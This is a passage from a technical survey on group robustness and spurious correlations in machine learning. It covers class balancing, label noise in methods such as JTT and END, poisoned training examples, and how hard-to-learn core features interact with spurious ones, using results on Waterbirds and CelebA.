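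Some earlier results suggested that the group-balanced set was not essential. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) split the training data in two and trained a network on one part. They then refitted its last layer on the other part, with balanced classes but unbalanced groups. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over ordinary training with balanced classes, apparently without additional data.

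Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining helps. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1.0, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining generally beat ERM on all the data only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They attribute much of the earlier gain to a weak baseline on CelebA and CivilComments and to the better-balanced validation images on Waterbirds. Retraining alone will therefore probably help little when the held-out data is a random sample of the skewed training set. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from that of quantity, because raising the ratio at a constant total also adds minority examples.

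### Rare classes combined with rare groups

Balancing the classes needs no group labels, but it can make a small group even smaller. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that subsampling the larger class lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The reason is clear from the numbers:

| Group | All training images | After balancing classes by subsampling |
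|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | About 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | About 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

On Waterbirds, subsampling the larger class makes the classes equal in size, but the background still matches the bird in 95% of images, and the model has far fewer landbirds on water to learn from. The same method helped on CelebA, where the only small group is blond men. They belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

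Reweighting the classes instead caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments, and it ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class, which is consistent with memorization. They trained for longer than usual, about three times as long on CelebA, and well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Discarding some of the larger class and then reweighting the remaining data did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

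More data from the larger class can help if it contains counterexamples. An experiment in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, with 100 images in the smaller class. Images from one hospital made up 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger, so the hospital was a spurious feature. Accuracy averaged over the groups was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose with a moderate surplus of the larger class, and fell again when the surplus was very large. The added images probably helped at first because one in ten of them broke the correlation.

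Reweighting can also harm a small group when the groups' outcome rates truly differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu and Hernandez, 2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7% to 14% of cases were positive. Reweighting made the two groups' miss rates more equal, partly by raising the rate in the group where positive cases were more common. When that group was also the minority, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 people. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the harm was visible only in each group's error rates.

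### Choosing a remedy

| Choice | Where it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard majority data | A pretrained network already has good features | Too little data remains, as on MultiNLI |
| Reweight, with a strong penalty or early stopping | The majority data still has something to teach the network | The network memorizes the minority if training goes on too long |
| Retrain only the last layer | The network has learned the core feature, and some minority examples are held out | The held-out set is as skewed as the training set |
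| Collect more minority examples | The minority group looks different to the network | High cost |

The first three options are easy enough to compare on the same validation data, if it has enough minority examples. If all three leave a large gap between training and test accuracy on the minority group, the user probably needs new examples. These should be as varied as possible and include hard cases, because near-duplicates add little more than copies do.

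Adding examples from a group does not always improve a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on image and text datasets, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples constant. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's low initial accuracy on it consistently predicted how much that accuracy would improve.

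The gain did correlate with how far apart the pretrained model's features placed the two subgroups. Alloula and colleagues also proved that if the features of two subgroups are nearly indistinguishable within each class, changing their shares of the training data cannot change subgroup accuracy much when only the last layer is fine-tuned. Before paying for new images, a user can check whether a simple classifier can tell the minority from the majority within a class using the pretrained features. If it cannot, majority images may be just as useful as minority ones. The subgroups in these experiments were mostly defined by attributes such as age or image source, not by a strong spurious correlation, so the check still needs testing on data like Waterbirds.

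## Mislabelled training examples

Extra minority examples help only if their labels are correct. Wrong labels are a particular problem for methods that infer groups, because a model tends to have a high loss on both minority and mislabelled examples.

Methods for noisy labels and methods for spurious correlations treat the same examples in opposite ways. Co-teaching, a method for noisy labels, trains two networks on low-loss examples because a high loss suggests a wrong label. JTT, a method for spurious correlations, adds extra copies of the examples that an early model gets wrong because an error suggests a minority example. Co-teaching might therefore discard the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds as mislabelled, while JTT copies wrong labels many times when the data is badly labelled. JTT may also copy hard examples that are correctly labelled, but this at least repeats a correct label.

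*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) studies this conflict directly. It cites earlier work that found up to 40% of labels were wrong in image datasets annotated by people.

### The error set under random noise

Mislabelled images can quickly come to dominate JTT's error set, the training images that its first model misclassifies. Suppose that model classifies Waterbirds images by background alone, and each training label has the same chance of being flipped to the other class. The error set then contains every image whose recorded label disagrees with its background. These are the majority images with flipped labels and the minority images with correct ones. Minority images with flipped labels are left out because their labels match the background.

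| Labels flipped | Mislabelled majority images in the error set | Correctly labelled minority images in the error set | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 100% |
| 10% | 456 | 216 | 32% |
| 20% | 911 | 192 | 17% |
| 30% | 1,367 | 168 | 11% |

JTT gives extra weight to mislabelled images as well as to the minority-group images it is meant to find. The two kinds are equally numerous when the noise rate equals the minority's share of the data, so this happens at a lower noise rate when the minority is smaller. On Waterbirds that share is 5.0%, and at 10% noise under a third of the images that get extra weight are from the minority group.

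Unlike this one, a real first model also misclassifies some correctly labelled majority images, which makes the error set worse. But it may have memorized some of the flipped labels, which keeps those images out of it.

### JTT on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA

Oh and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and trained a ResNet-50 with six methods. Besides ERM and JTT, they tested:

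- ERM with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that puts less emphasis on high-loss examples.
- Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains one model to be biased and gives a second model more weight on the examples where the biased one has a high loss.
- Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which learns to predict group labels from a small labelled set and then runs Group DRO on the predictions.
- END, their own method, which selects examples by uncertainty instead of loss.

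The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| ERM, generalized cross-entropy | 67.4 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
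| SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, JTT was 16 points better than ERM when the labels were clean but 8 points worse at 10% label noise. At 20% and 30% noise, JTT misclassified nearly the whole worst group, while ERM lost only about 6 points in all.

JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell, from 86.5% to 67.0%, 13.5% and 10.7%. The last two figures are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model must have learned something systematically wrong. It did so because JTT duplicated mislabelled images. Oh and colleagues added the error set to the training data 50 times, so each image in it appears 51 times and every other image once. With the background-only first model and 20% noise, the 911 mislabelled majority images become 46,461 copies, against 3,644 correctly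 labelled majority images, so about 93% of the majority images used to train the second model have the wrong label.

The correctly labelled minority images in the error set also appear 51 times. Like the copies of the mislabelled images, they link land to "waterbird" and water to "landbird", which reverses the original correlation. A model that learned this reversed rule would classify every minority image correctly and every majority image incorrectly. Its average accuracy would be 5%, not far from the observed 10.7%. Oh and colleagues saw this pattern in a small synthetic dataset with 20% random labels, where JTT's decision boundary fit the minority but not the majority.

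With 50 added copies, wrong labels outnumber right ones among the majority images once the noise rate exceeds 1/52, or 1.9%. At 10% noise, the real model performed better than expected from this calculation, perhaps because its first stage had memorized some of the flipped labels.

The methods ranked differently on CelebA. LfF was almost unaffected by 10% noise on Waterbirds but fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA. At 10% noise on CelebA, JTT still beat ERM by 27 points and narrowly beat SSA. At 20%, JTT's standard deviation was 36 points, so some runs must have done far worse than others.

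The make-up of the error set cannot explain why JTT did better on CelebA at 10% noise. Blond men are only 0.9% of CelebA's training images, so mislabelled images should outnumber them by about 13 to one, against about two to one for the Waterbirds minority. The two experiments also differed in the amount of data, the penalty on large weights and the length of the first stage, any of which could matter. Resistance to noise on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of resistance on another.

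### Noise when the groups are known

Knowing the background of every image does not fully solve the problem, because a group depends on the label too. If the user forms groups from the recorded labels, wrong labels move images into the wrong group. With 10% random flips, the Waterbirds training set would look like this:

| Recorded group | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
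| Landbirds on land | 3,148 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 166 | 106 | 39% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 350 | 87% |
| Waterbirds on water | 951 | 18 | 2% |

Seven out of eight examples labelled "waterbirds on land" would be landbirds. Group balancing would give this group a quarter of the total weight, and Group DRO would probably give it more, since its loss would stay high.

The measured losses are smaller than this suggests, at least for last-layer retraining. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues refitted the last layer with correct background labels and noisy class labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with group reweighting fell from 91.6% on clean labels to 90.9% at 10% noise and 84.8% at 30%. With subsampling, it fell from 92.3% to 89.5% and 78.1% at the same noise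 levels. On CelebA, both methods lost less than 5 percentage points at 30% noise.

These losses are moderate partly because the network itself had trained on clean labels and the data for refitting came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. Even with groups based on the recorded labels, only about 28% of the recorded waterbirds on land in the validation set would be mislabelled at 10% noise. A user who refits on a skewed training set should expect a larger loss.

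*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on MultiNLI sentence pairs after flipping some of the labels. JTT did poorly even at low noise rates. Group DRO with annotated groups did worse than the paper's method, which trains a second network to assign the groups and creates new examples by blending minority examples with others.

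### Noise and ordinary training

Random noise can also push ERM itself towards the spurious feature. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analysed a linear classifier with enough irrelevant features to memorize every training example. As in the earlier work on memorization, training favours small weights, and memorizing examples makes the weights larger.

In Waterbirds, label noise shrinks the advantage of using the bird instead of the background. With clean labels, a classifier that uses only the bird has nothing to memorize, while one that uses only the background has to memorize the 240 minority images. At 10% noise, the bird classifier has to memorize all 480 flipped labels and the background classifier 672 images, a difference of 192. At 30%, the numbers are 1,439 and 1,535, a difference of 96.

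In general, if the spurious feature matches the true label in a share γ of n examples and a share η of the labels is flipped, the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) examples. Qiao and Low proved that the spurious classifier is very likely to have the smaller weights overall if

$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{sp}}\|^2\;\ge\;n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

where C is the average cost of memorizing one example. The left side measures how much larger the weights on the core features have to be, because those features are harder to learn. Noise lowers the right side, so the condition becomes easier to meet. In their simulations, noise raised the error of the minority group much more than that of the majority, and more training data reduced both.

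In synthetic tests, group DRO, invariant risk minimization and V-REx all resisted noise better than ERM. The last two methods compare training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. On real benchmarks with added noise, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that any of these methods outperformed ERM, and they suggest that the failure they analysed may be less pronounced in practice. Oh and colleagues' ERM results agree with this. Worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points on Waterbirds at 30% noise and hardly changed on CelebA. Random noise therefore seems to do much more damage through group inference than through ordinary training.

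### Deliberately planted examples

An attacker can add bad examples to a model's training data, and group inference can make these more effective. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted such examples in Waterbirds, where they made up 1% of the training set. JTT's first stage flagged 98.5% of them, compared with 94.6% of the real waterbirds on land, 36.9% of the landbirds on water and 5.0% of the majority images.

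To measure the harm, the researchers compared ordinary JTT with a version in which they removed the planted examples from the error set by hand. The planted examples had their intended effect on 20.4% of test images with ordinary JTT and 0.5% with the hand-corrected version. On CelebA, the figures were 97.7% and 0.3%.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, no cut-off on the loss can separate the real minority from the planted examples. The proof covers planted examples made by flipping the labels of the group that the first model classifies most confidently. If the model gives images in that group an average probability of 95% for their true class, it gives their flipped labels an average of only 5%. The planted examples then tend to have the highest loss, as long as the model gives the recorded label in every real group an average probability above 5%.

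To turn this statement about averages into one about individual examples, the proof assumes that the two probabilities are independent and vary equally, with a standard deviation σ. Let μ_c be the average probability that the model gives the recorded label in a real group, and μ_p the average for the planted examples. A real example then has a lower loss than a planted one with probability above 1 − ε if

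$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

For 90% certainty, the spread can be at most about 12% of the gap between the averages, which is strict for real images. The argument also applies to accidental labelling mistakes in an easy group, because it does not depend on why the label is wrong. It covers only methods that rank examples by loss, so it does not rule out methods that use other information.

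Removing suspicious examples instead causes the opposite harm. A defence that discards outliers during training removed most of the planted examples but also most of the smallest real group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with this defence and 54.8% with a version that could not discard minority images. Combining the defence with group inference did not resolve the conflict between removing planted examples and keeping minority ones.

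### Selecting examples by uncertainty

END replaces the loss with the model's uncertainty, which it measures by the entropy of the predicted probabilities p_c for the classes c:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

The entropy of a model's prediction doesn't depend on the image's recorded label. Suppose a model gives a waterbird on water a 99% probability of being a waterbird, but the recorded label is "landbird". The loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.06. For a waterbird on land, which is a minority image, the bird and the background suggest different classes, so the model might give each class 50%. The loss and the entropy are then both 0.69. Ranking by loss therefore puts the mislabelled image first, while ranking by entropy puts the minority image first.

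Oh and colleagues proved two results for a linear model with many independent binary features. The most uncertain examples are no more likely than others to be mislabelled. However, if a share η of all labels is wrong, then among the share θ of examples with the highest loss, the proportion mislabelled is at least min(1, η/θ), minus a term that shrinks as the number of features grows. With 10% label noise, nearly all of the 10% of examples with the highest loss would be mislabelled.

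This approach needs a first model that has not memorized the wrong labels and is uncertain about minority examples. A model that relied only on the background would be confidently wrong about waterbirds on land, so selecting examples by entropy would miss them. END therefore trains its first model with a loss that limits the effect of any one example, adds a penalty for confident predictions, and averages the predictions of several versions of the network saved during training. It then adds copies of the most uncertain examples to the data and trains a second model with ERM.

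At 30% noise on Waterbirds, minority images made up as much as 30% of the selected images, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. END used 100 added copies on Waterbirds, twice as many as JTT, so its better results there came from the choice of examples, not from gentler weighting. Its worst-group accuracy stayed within about 5 points of the clean result on both datasets. SSA was better on Waterbirds at 10% noise (87.2% against 84.2%) and on clean labels, so END is useful mainly when noise is substantial.

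Flipped labels are artificial, so Oh and colleagues also tried a task with natural measurement noise, predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein. On the Davis dataset, the worst-group squared error was 0.86 for ERM, 1.20 for a method that copied high-loss examples, and 0.79 for END. END's small advantage over ERM is well within the variation between runs.

### Limiting the complexity of the weights

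*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) still uses the loss to choose which examples get extra weight, but restricts which sets of examples can receive it. The method alternates between training an image classifier and training a second model that assigns each image a weight between 0 and 1. The second model is trained to give high weights to images with a high loss. It is deliberately simple, for example a single linear layer with a penalty on its size, and its inputs are the classifier's features and the recorded label.

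The method assumes that, within each class, a simple feature such as the background separates the minority from the majority. Randomly mislabelled images share no such feature, so a simple weighting model should not be able to single them out. On a synthetic dataset, the simple model gave extra weight only to minority examples, while JTT gave it mainly to mislabelled ones. The paper also reports clearly better worst-group accuracy than JTT on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. On clean data, the two methods were within a point of each other. On Waterbirds, for example, the linear version reached 86.4% and JTT 86.6%.

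The assumption may not hold, because the weighting model receives the recorded label. At 10% noise, the simple rule "recorded as a waterbird, on a land background" selects 350 mislabelled landbirds along with 50 real waterbirds. Limiting complexity prevents the method from selecting mislabelled images one by one, but a simple rule can still select a group that contains them. The paper acknowledges that if the weighting model could isolate the mislabelled examples, the classifier would memorize them.

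### Using a small clean set

A set of examples with correct class and group labels makes it possible to measure whether a training example helps. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, do this with a method called GSR:

1. Set aside part of the training data, such as a tenth, and train a network by ERM on the rest.
2. Refit the last layer on the part set aside, starting with equal weights.
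3. Estimate how a slightly higher weight on each example would change the loss of each group in the clean set, giving most importance to the groups with the highest loss.
4. Raise the weights of the examples that would lower the loss, reduce the others, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is the influence function. For example i it is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

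θ stands for the last layer's parameters, the two gradients are those of the clean-set loss and the example's loss with respect to θ, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Calculating H for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but it is practical for the last layer. A mislabelled example usually pulls the classifier in a direction that raises the clean-set loss, so the example's weight falls towards zero.

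On clean data, GSR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 78.5% on MultiNLI. Qiao and colleagues then flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data set aside. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority images received weights near zero.

This was a fairly mild test of the full training process. If the part set aside is a tenth of the data, flipping 40% of its labels changes 4% of all training labels, and the network had learned its features from the clean remainder. A user with a clean group-labelled set could also refit the last layer on that set alone, without the noisy labels. On Waterbirds, this simpler method did as well as GSR. GSR's advantage was clearer on MultiNLI, where the simpler method reached 74.7%.

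### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before inferring groups. For each example, they find the k nearest examples in the network's feature space and replace its label with the most common label among them. If 30% of labels are wrong at random and all the neighbours truly belong to the same class, a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 2% of the time. More noise therefore requires more neighbours, but a larger neighbourhood may include examples of another class.

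They combined this step with two methods that select errors and then refit the last layer. RAD comes from *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* and takes the errors of a heavily restricted linear model. SELF, from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, keeps the examples with the highest loss. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent:

| Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
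|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD after correction | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF after correction | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |

SELF failed even faster than JTT, probably because it refits the last layer on the high-loss examples alone. Correction restored most of the accuracy of both methods. On CelebA with 30% noise, it raised RAD's accuracy from 0% to 79.5%. SELF remained unstable on CelebA even after correction, with a standard deviation of 23 points at 10% noise.

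The vote works only if the features group examples by class more than by background. Otherwise a waterbird on land may have mostly landbirds as neighbours, and the correction would mislabel it. Stromberg and colleagues used features from a network trained on clean labels, which makes good grouping more likely. They cite evidence that features are fairly robust to noisy training labels, but their main test does not cover this. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains become much smaller when noise affects the whole training process.

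### Noise concentrated in one group

The tests above that flipped labels all used the same rate in every group. Real mistakes may be more common in some groups than in others. For example, an annotator who is unsure about a bird may go by the background and label a waterbird on land as a landbird.

Suppose 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land are mislabelled as landbirds. Only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but 39% of the smallest group is mislabelled. The wrong labels agree with the background, so a model that relies on the background has a low loss on them. JTT's error set would contain none of the 22, only correctly labelled examples. This removes the conflict over high-loss examples, but the 22 are lost from the smallest group and now strengthen the spurious correlation. Methods that look for label errors among high-loss examples would miss them.

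Jo and colleagues give each group g its own label-noise rate η_g and call the noise "subgroup-concentrated" when only some groups have wrong labels. They found that neighbour-based correction performs even worse when the noise falls in minority groups. This correction uses a vote among neighbours, which is reliable when most of their labels are right. If a mislabelled image's neighbours come from a group with 40% wrong labels, a vote among 25 of them fails about 15% of the time.

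Their own method, POTER, compares the training data with a small clean reference set made up mostly of minority examples. It calculates the cheapest way to transform one set into the other, where the cost of matching two examples is the squared distance between their features and matches are possible only within the same recorded class. The calculation gives each training example a score f_i, which is higher if extra weight on that example would make the two sets harder to match. The example's new weight is proportional to

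$$w_i^0\,\exp(-f_i/\tau)$$

where w_i⁰ is its starting weight and τ controls how strongly the scores matter. A landbird recorded as a waterbird is far from the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both uniform and concentrated noise. POTER needs correct class and group labels for the reference set and features in which the two kinds of bird are far apart. It can lower the weight of a waterbird recorded as a landbird, but it cannot restore that image to its own group, so a badly mislabelled minority still shrinks.

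Even uniform noise affects small groups more. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped labels at random in text and tabular datasets and measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error changed more for the smallest demographic group than for the largest, whether the flipped labels were in the training or the test data. Three training methods designed for noisy labels protected the majority group up to about 25% noise, but the minority group remained sensitive to noise even at low rates.

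### Auditing the labels

Before choosing a method, a user can estimate the label noise by having people relabel a random sample without seeing the recorded labels. If they find no mistakes in 60 images, the noise rate is probably below 5%, the rate at which mislabelled images make up half of the idealized error set on Waterbirds. About 160 images without a mistake would show that the rate is probably below 1.9%, where adding 50 copies of each image in that set starts to reverse the majority's labels.

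Each recorded minority group needs its own check, because an overall noise rate can hide noise concentrated in one group. Random mistakes accumulate in the recorded minority groups and are easy to find there. At 10% noise, about 17 of every 20 recorded waterbirds on land would be landbirds. Minority images mislabelled into a majority group are much harder to find. In the example of concentrated noise, 22 waterbirds are hidden among about 3,500 recorded landbirds on land, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain none or one of them. A better search would start with images where a group-balanced classifier, or a vote among neighbours, predicts a class that matches neither the recorded label nor the background.

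High loss is still useful for deciding which labels to check. With the background-only model and 10% noise, the error set has 672 images and contains 456 of the 480 wrong labels. Relabelling those 672 by hand would correct 95% of the wrong labels and identify the other 216 images as real minority examples. Adebayo and colleagues rank training labels by each label's estimated influence on a chosen group's results. Their ranking was 10% to 40% better than ranking by loss at finding the labels whose correction would improve those results.

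The validation and test labels should come first, since they determine which method seems to work. With two classes and a share η of test labels flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta$$

If 10% of the test labels are flipped at random, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 82%, and every difference between two methods shrinks by a fifth. Noise concentrated in one group can reverse a ranking. If most of the test set's waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", the model that relies on the background will get the better score.

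The audit results narrow the choice of method. JTT is reasonable only when the noise rate is well below the minority's share of the data, and making fewer copies of the misclassified examples makes it safer. With more random noise, last-layer retraining and GSR are options if a clean group-labelled set is available for training. If not, END and neighbour correction have the best published results. When the labelling mistakes are concentrated in a small group, relabelling that group probably takes less work and is more reliable than any of these methods.

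## High variation within a class and slowly learned features

Even when every label is correct, a class is hard to learn if its members look very different from one another. Concept variation is the extent of these differences. It differs from concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes.

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes a class as a mixture of subtypes, a few common and many rare. Suppose a class has 1,000 training images and includes 100 rare subtypes, each 0.1% of the class. Together they make up a tenth of the class, but about 37 of them will have no training image and another 37 will have only one. If that image looks nothing like the rest of the class, the network has to memorize it to recognize the subtype later. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that a learning algorithm cannot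 reliably tell such an example from noise or an outlier. Early stopping and strong weight penalties, which keep a network from memorizing minority groups, may therefore reduce accuracy on rare subtypes.

These failures can occur without a spurious feature. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures in X-rays. It detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of cases. Rarity alone does not explain these gaps, because the rarest type by location, at 5% of cases, was detected 95.7% of the time. In a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the network did best on images with metal hardware, which made up 11% of abnormal cases, and worst on degenerative joint disease,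 which made up 43%. But the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so label noise may explain part of that result.

### How a spurious feature hides the problem

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that detects collapsed lungs. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with the condition showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the poor performance on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

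A spurious feature can hide a model's difficulty with unusual members of a class in the same way. Suppose a model recognizes ordinary cows 95% of the time on any background, and unusual cows 95% of the time on grass but 40% elsewhere. If 80% of each kind stand on grass, accuracy on unusual cows is 84%, which looks acceptable. A method that stops the model from using grass, without teaching it anything about unusual cows, would lower that accuracy to 40%. Yang and colleagues suspected something similar with can openers, but their test was too small to confirm it.

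### A varied core feature and a stable spurious one

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, use a simple model of the cow problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and each image has two features:

$$z_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad z_{\text{sp}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2)$$

Here a is +1 for one background and −1 for the other, and it matches the label in a fraction p of the training images. Cows vary a lot, so σ is large, while σ_sp is small because grass looks much the same everywhere.

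If σ_sp is close to zero, the classifier with the lowest possible error on the training distribution predicts the sign of

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,z_{\text{core}}+a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

More variation in the core feature lowers its weight, while the weight on the background depends only on p. With p = 0.95, the accuracies are:

| Core variation σ | Core feature alone | Best training classifier, majority | Best training classifier, minority |
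|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 99.3% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 69.1% | over 99.9% | 0.7% |

Every row has 5% counterexamples, so variation alone turns a mild weakness into an almost complete failure. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, large models misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group. Xue and colleagues point out that this theorem applies here when σ is at least 1 and the correlation is nearly perfect. Overall accuracy is then at most two thirds once the background is unrelated to the label.

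This explains why the trained network favors the background, but not why it learns the background first. If a class consists of k equally common subtypes, each with its own recognizable feature, the weight on each subtype's feature grows in proportion to 1/k in the first step of gradient descent, because only that share of the images contains it. The background's weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1, or 0.9, as in the example of statistical skew. With two or more subtypes, the background therefore outweighs each core feature after one step, and the model misclassifies every minority example.

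Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar condition for extremely wide networks. The spurious feature dominates early training if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority's share of the data. On Waterbirds, where α is about 0.95, the background has to be only 11% stronger than the bird. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fed it birds and backgrounds separately, its response to backgrounds levelled off much sooner than its response to birds.

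Training on captions can reverse the effect of variation. In Xue and colleagues' model, a loss like CLIP's gives the core feature a weight of 1 + σ² and the background a weight of 2p − 1, because the loss rewards matching each image to its own caption rather than to those of other cows. With σ = 1, accuracy on the minority rises to 69%, but only if the captions describe how each cow looks rather than just repeating the label. The evidence from real images is weaker. Removing the comparisons within each class made networks trained from scratch less robust, but not small networks trained on top of frozen encoders. In earlier experiments, other researchers attributed CLIP's robustness to its varied training images rather than its loss.

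### The timing assumption behind group inference

Methods such as JTT and SPARE rely on a point in training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one, so it misclassifies minority examples. If the network has already learned part of the core feature by then, it classifies some minority examples correctly and the method fails to identify them.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested this assumption on strings of bits, each +1 or −1. One function of some of the bits determines the label and serves as the core feature. A simpler function of other bits is the spurious feature, and it agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples. They compared two kinds of function:

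- **Parity** is the product of all the bits. Knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer, so a network cannot learn it a little at a time.
- **A staircase** is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. The first bit alone predicts the answer better than chance, and each further bit improves the prediction.

A small network learned a 4-bit spurious parity almost completely before it made any progress on a 10-bit core parity that agreed with it 90% of the time. With staircase functions of 7 and 14 bits, the network learned both at once. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data, where learning the simple parts of a pattern helps with learning the harder parts.

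They also calculated how much a learned spurious feature slows the core one. Once the network has learned the spurious parity, it gives that answer a probability of λ. The logistic loss pushes on each example in proportion to the probability of the wrong label, which is 1 − λ for the majority and λ for the minority. Weighted by the size of each group, the average push is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ when there is no correlation. The signal for learning the core feature is therefore weaker by a factor of

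$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This is 0.36 for λ = 0.9, 0.19 for 0.95 and 0.04 for 0.99, assuming the rest of the network has not yet learned anything.

On the parity task, JTT and SPARE found the minority group successfully. Qiu and colleagues then tried two harder cases, a staircase task with 60,000 examples and pictures that combine a cat or dog (core) with a truck or car (spurious). They measured the overlap between the inferred and true minority groups by the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. It stayed below 0.5 however long the first model trained. The table converts their final correlation scores into accuracy on balanced data:

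| Training | Staircase | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on data without the correlation | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM on data with the correlation | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Four methods that infer the minority | 34.5% to 64.0% | 39.0% to 57.5% |
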